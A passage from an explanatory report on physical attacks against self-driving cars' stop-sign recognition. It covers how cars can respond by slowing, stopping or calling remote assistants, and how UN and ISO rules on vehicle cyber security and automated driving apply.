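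Many cameras record an image row by row, so light that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across the sign in the image. Gupta and Passerone's 2026 survey includes an attack by Guo and colleagues that uses this effect. The spinning infrared display that Kühr and colleagues tested in 2026 also depends on the camera's exposure. A second camera of the same model, with the same timing and filter, may record a similar false image. Cameras that differ in exposure or in the light they admit are more useful for comparison, as is lidar, which doesn't form its image this way.

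### Slowing, stopping and calling for help

When its sources disagree about a sign, a car has to act before it can resolve the disagreement, and slowing down gives it more time. In simulation, Romano Martinez and colleagues adjusted their car's braking to shorten its stopping distance after it detected an altered stop sign, and it stopped a few metres before the sign. This helps when an attack only delays detection, though harder braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

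An attacker may want the car to stop. The cones in San Francisco left cars stuck until a technician arrived, and a check that halts the car at every contradiction, with no rule for starting again, would give pranksters another way to do the same. At a junction where only the map shows a stop sign, however, the car can stop as it would for a visible sign and drive on when the way is clear, so the attack delays each car by only a few seconds.

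Calling an assistant also takes staff time. Suppose that Waymo's fleet, which drives about 4 million miles a week, passed one mapped stop sign per mile and called an assistant for all 58 disagreements per 10,000 signs. Assistants would receive about 23,000 calls a week, which would take some 190 hours at 30 seconds each. A large company could staff this, but an attacker who covered many signs at once could create a queue. More importantly, an assistant who sees only the car's camera images cannot see a covered sign either. Assistants need the map or an older photograph beside the live picture, and even then they can make mistakes, as the one in Austin did when a Waymo had stopped for a school bus.

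### What rules and standards ask

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets approval requirements for vehicle cyber security and how manufacturers manage it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, closely links these requirements to the ISO 21434 standard. The regulation defines cyber security in terms of threats to electrical or electronic components. It lists manipulating the information a sensor collects as one such threat, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a doctored road sign as a related threat, but the gearbox example concerns the vehicle's own hardware.

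ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. It requires manufacturers to look for such limitations and reduce the risk from them, but leaves security attacks to other standards. A stop sign that the wind has blown down therefore fits the standard better than one that somebody has deliberately covered, although the car needs the same safe response to both.

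The UN's rules on automated driving are not yet in force as of December 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported their adoption on 24 June and said they would take effect in January 2027. In its official notice of 30 July, however, the United Nations (2026) told member countries that draft Regulation 185 would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties objected.

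According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must obey traffic rules and perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is demanding for patterns designed to mislead the system, since people can still read a sign despite most of them. It is less demanding for missing signs, because a competent driver may not notice them either. Several drivers noticed the fallen stop sign in Florida, but a competent driver new to the road might have driven through, so the standard does not clearly require a car to account for a sign that such a driver would miss.

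GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, explains that the draft also relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale. Approval alone would therefore not prove that a car had passed a hidden-sign test. Whether the manufacturer considered such signs would depend on its safety argument and on how closely the authority questioned it.

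The rules also limit excessive caution. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes British proposals for interpreting a requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. Slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn would be acceptable, even though other drivers have to adjust. On that basis, a brief stop at a mapped junction seems easy to defend, but blocking the junction until a technician arrives does not.

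Reporting rules may not cover some physical attacks on signs. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report when they identify a cyber security threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, even if nobody has compromised the unit. A bag over a sign doesn't threaten a control unit, so manufacturers would probably not have to report it unless another duty applied, for example after a crash.

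The United States takes part through a separate 1998 agreement. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on a matching global regulation and explained that each signatory decides through its own national process whether to adopt all or part of it. The UN vote does not by itself impose requirements on robotaxis in Phoenix or Austin.
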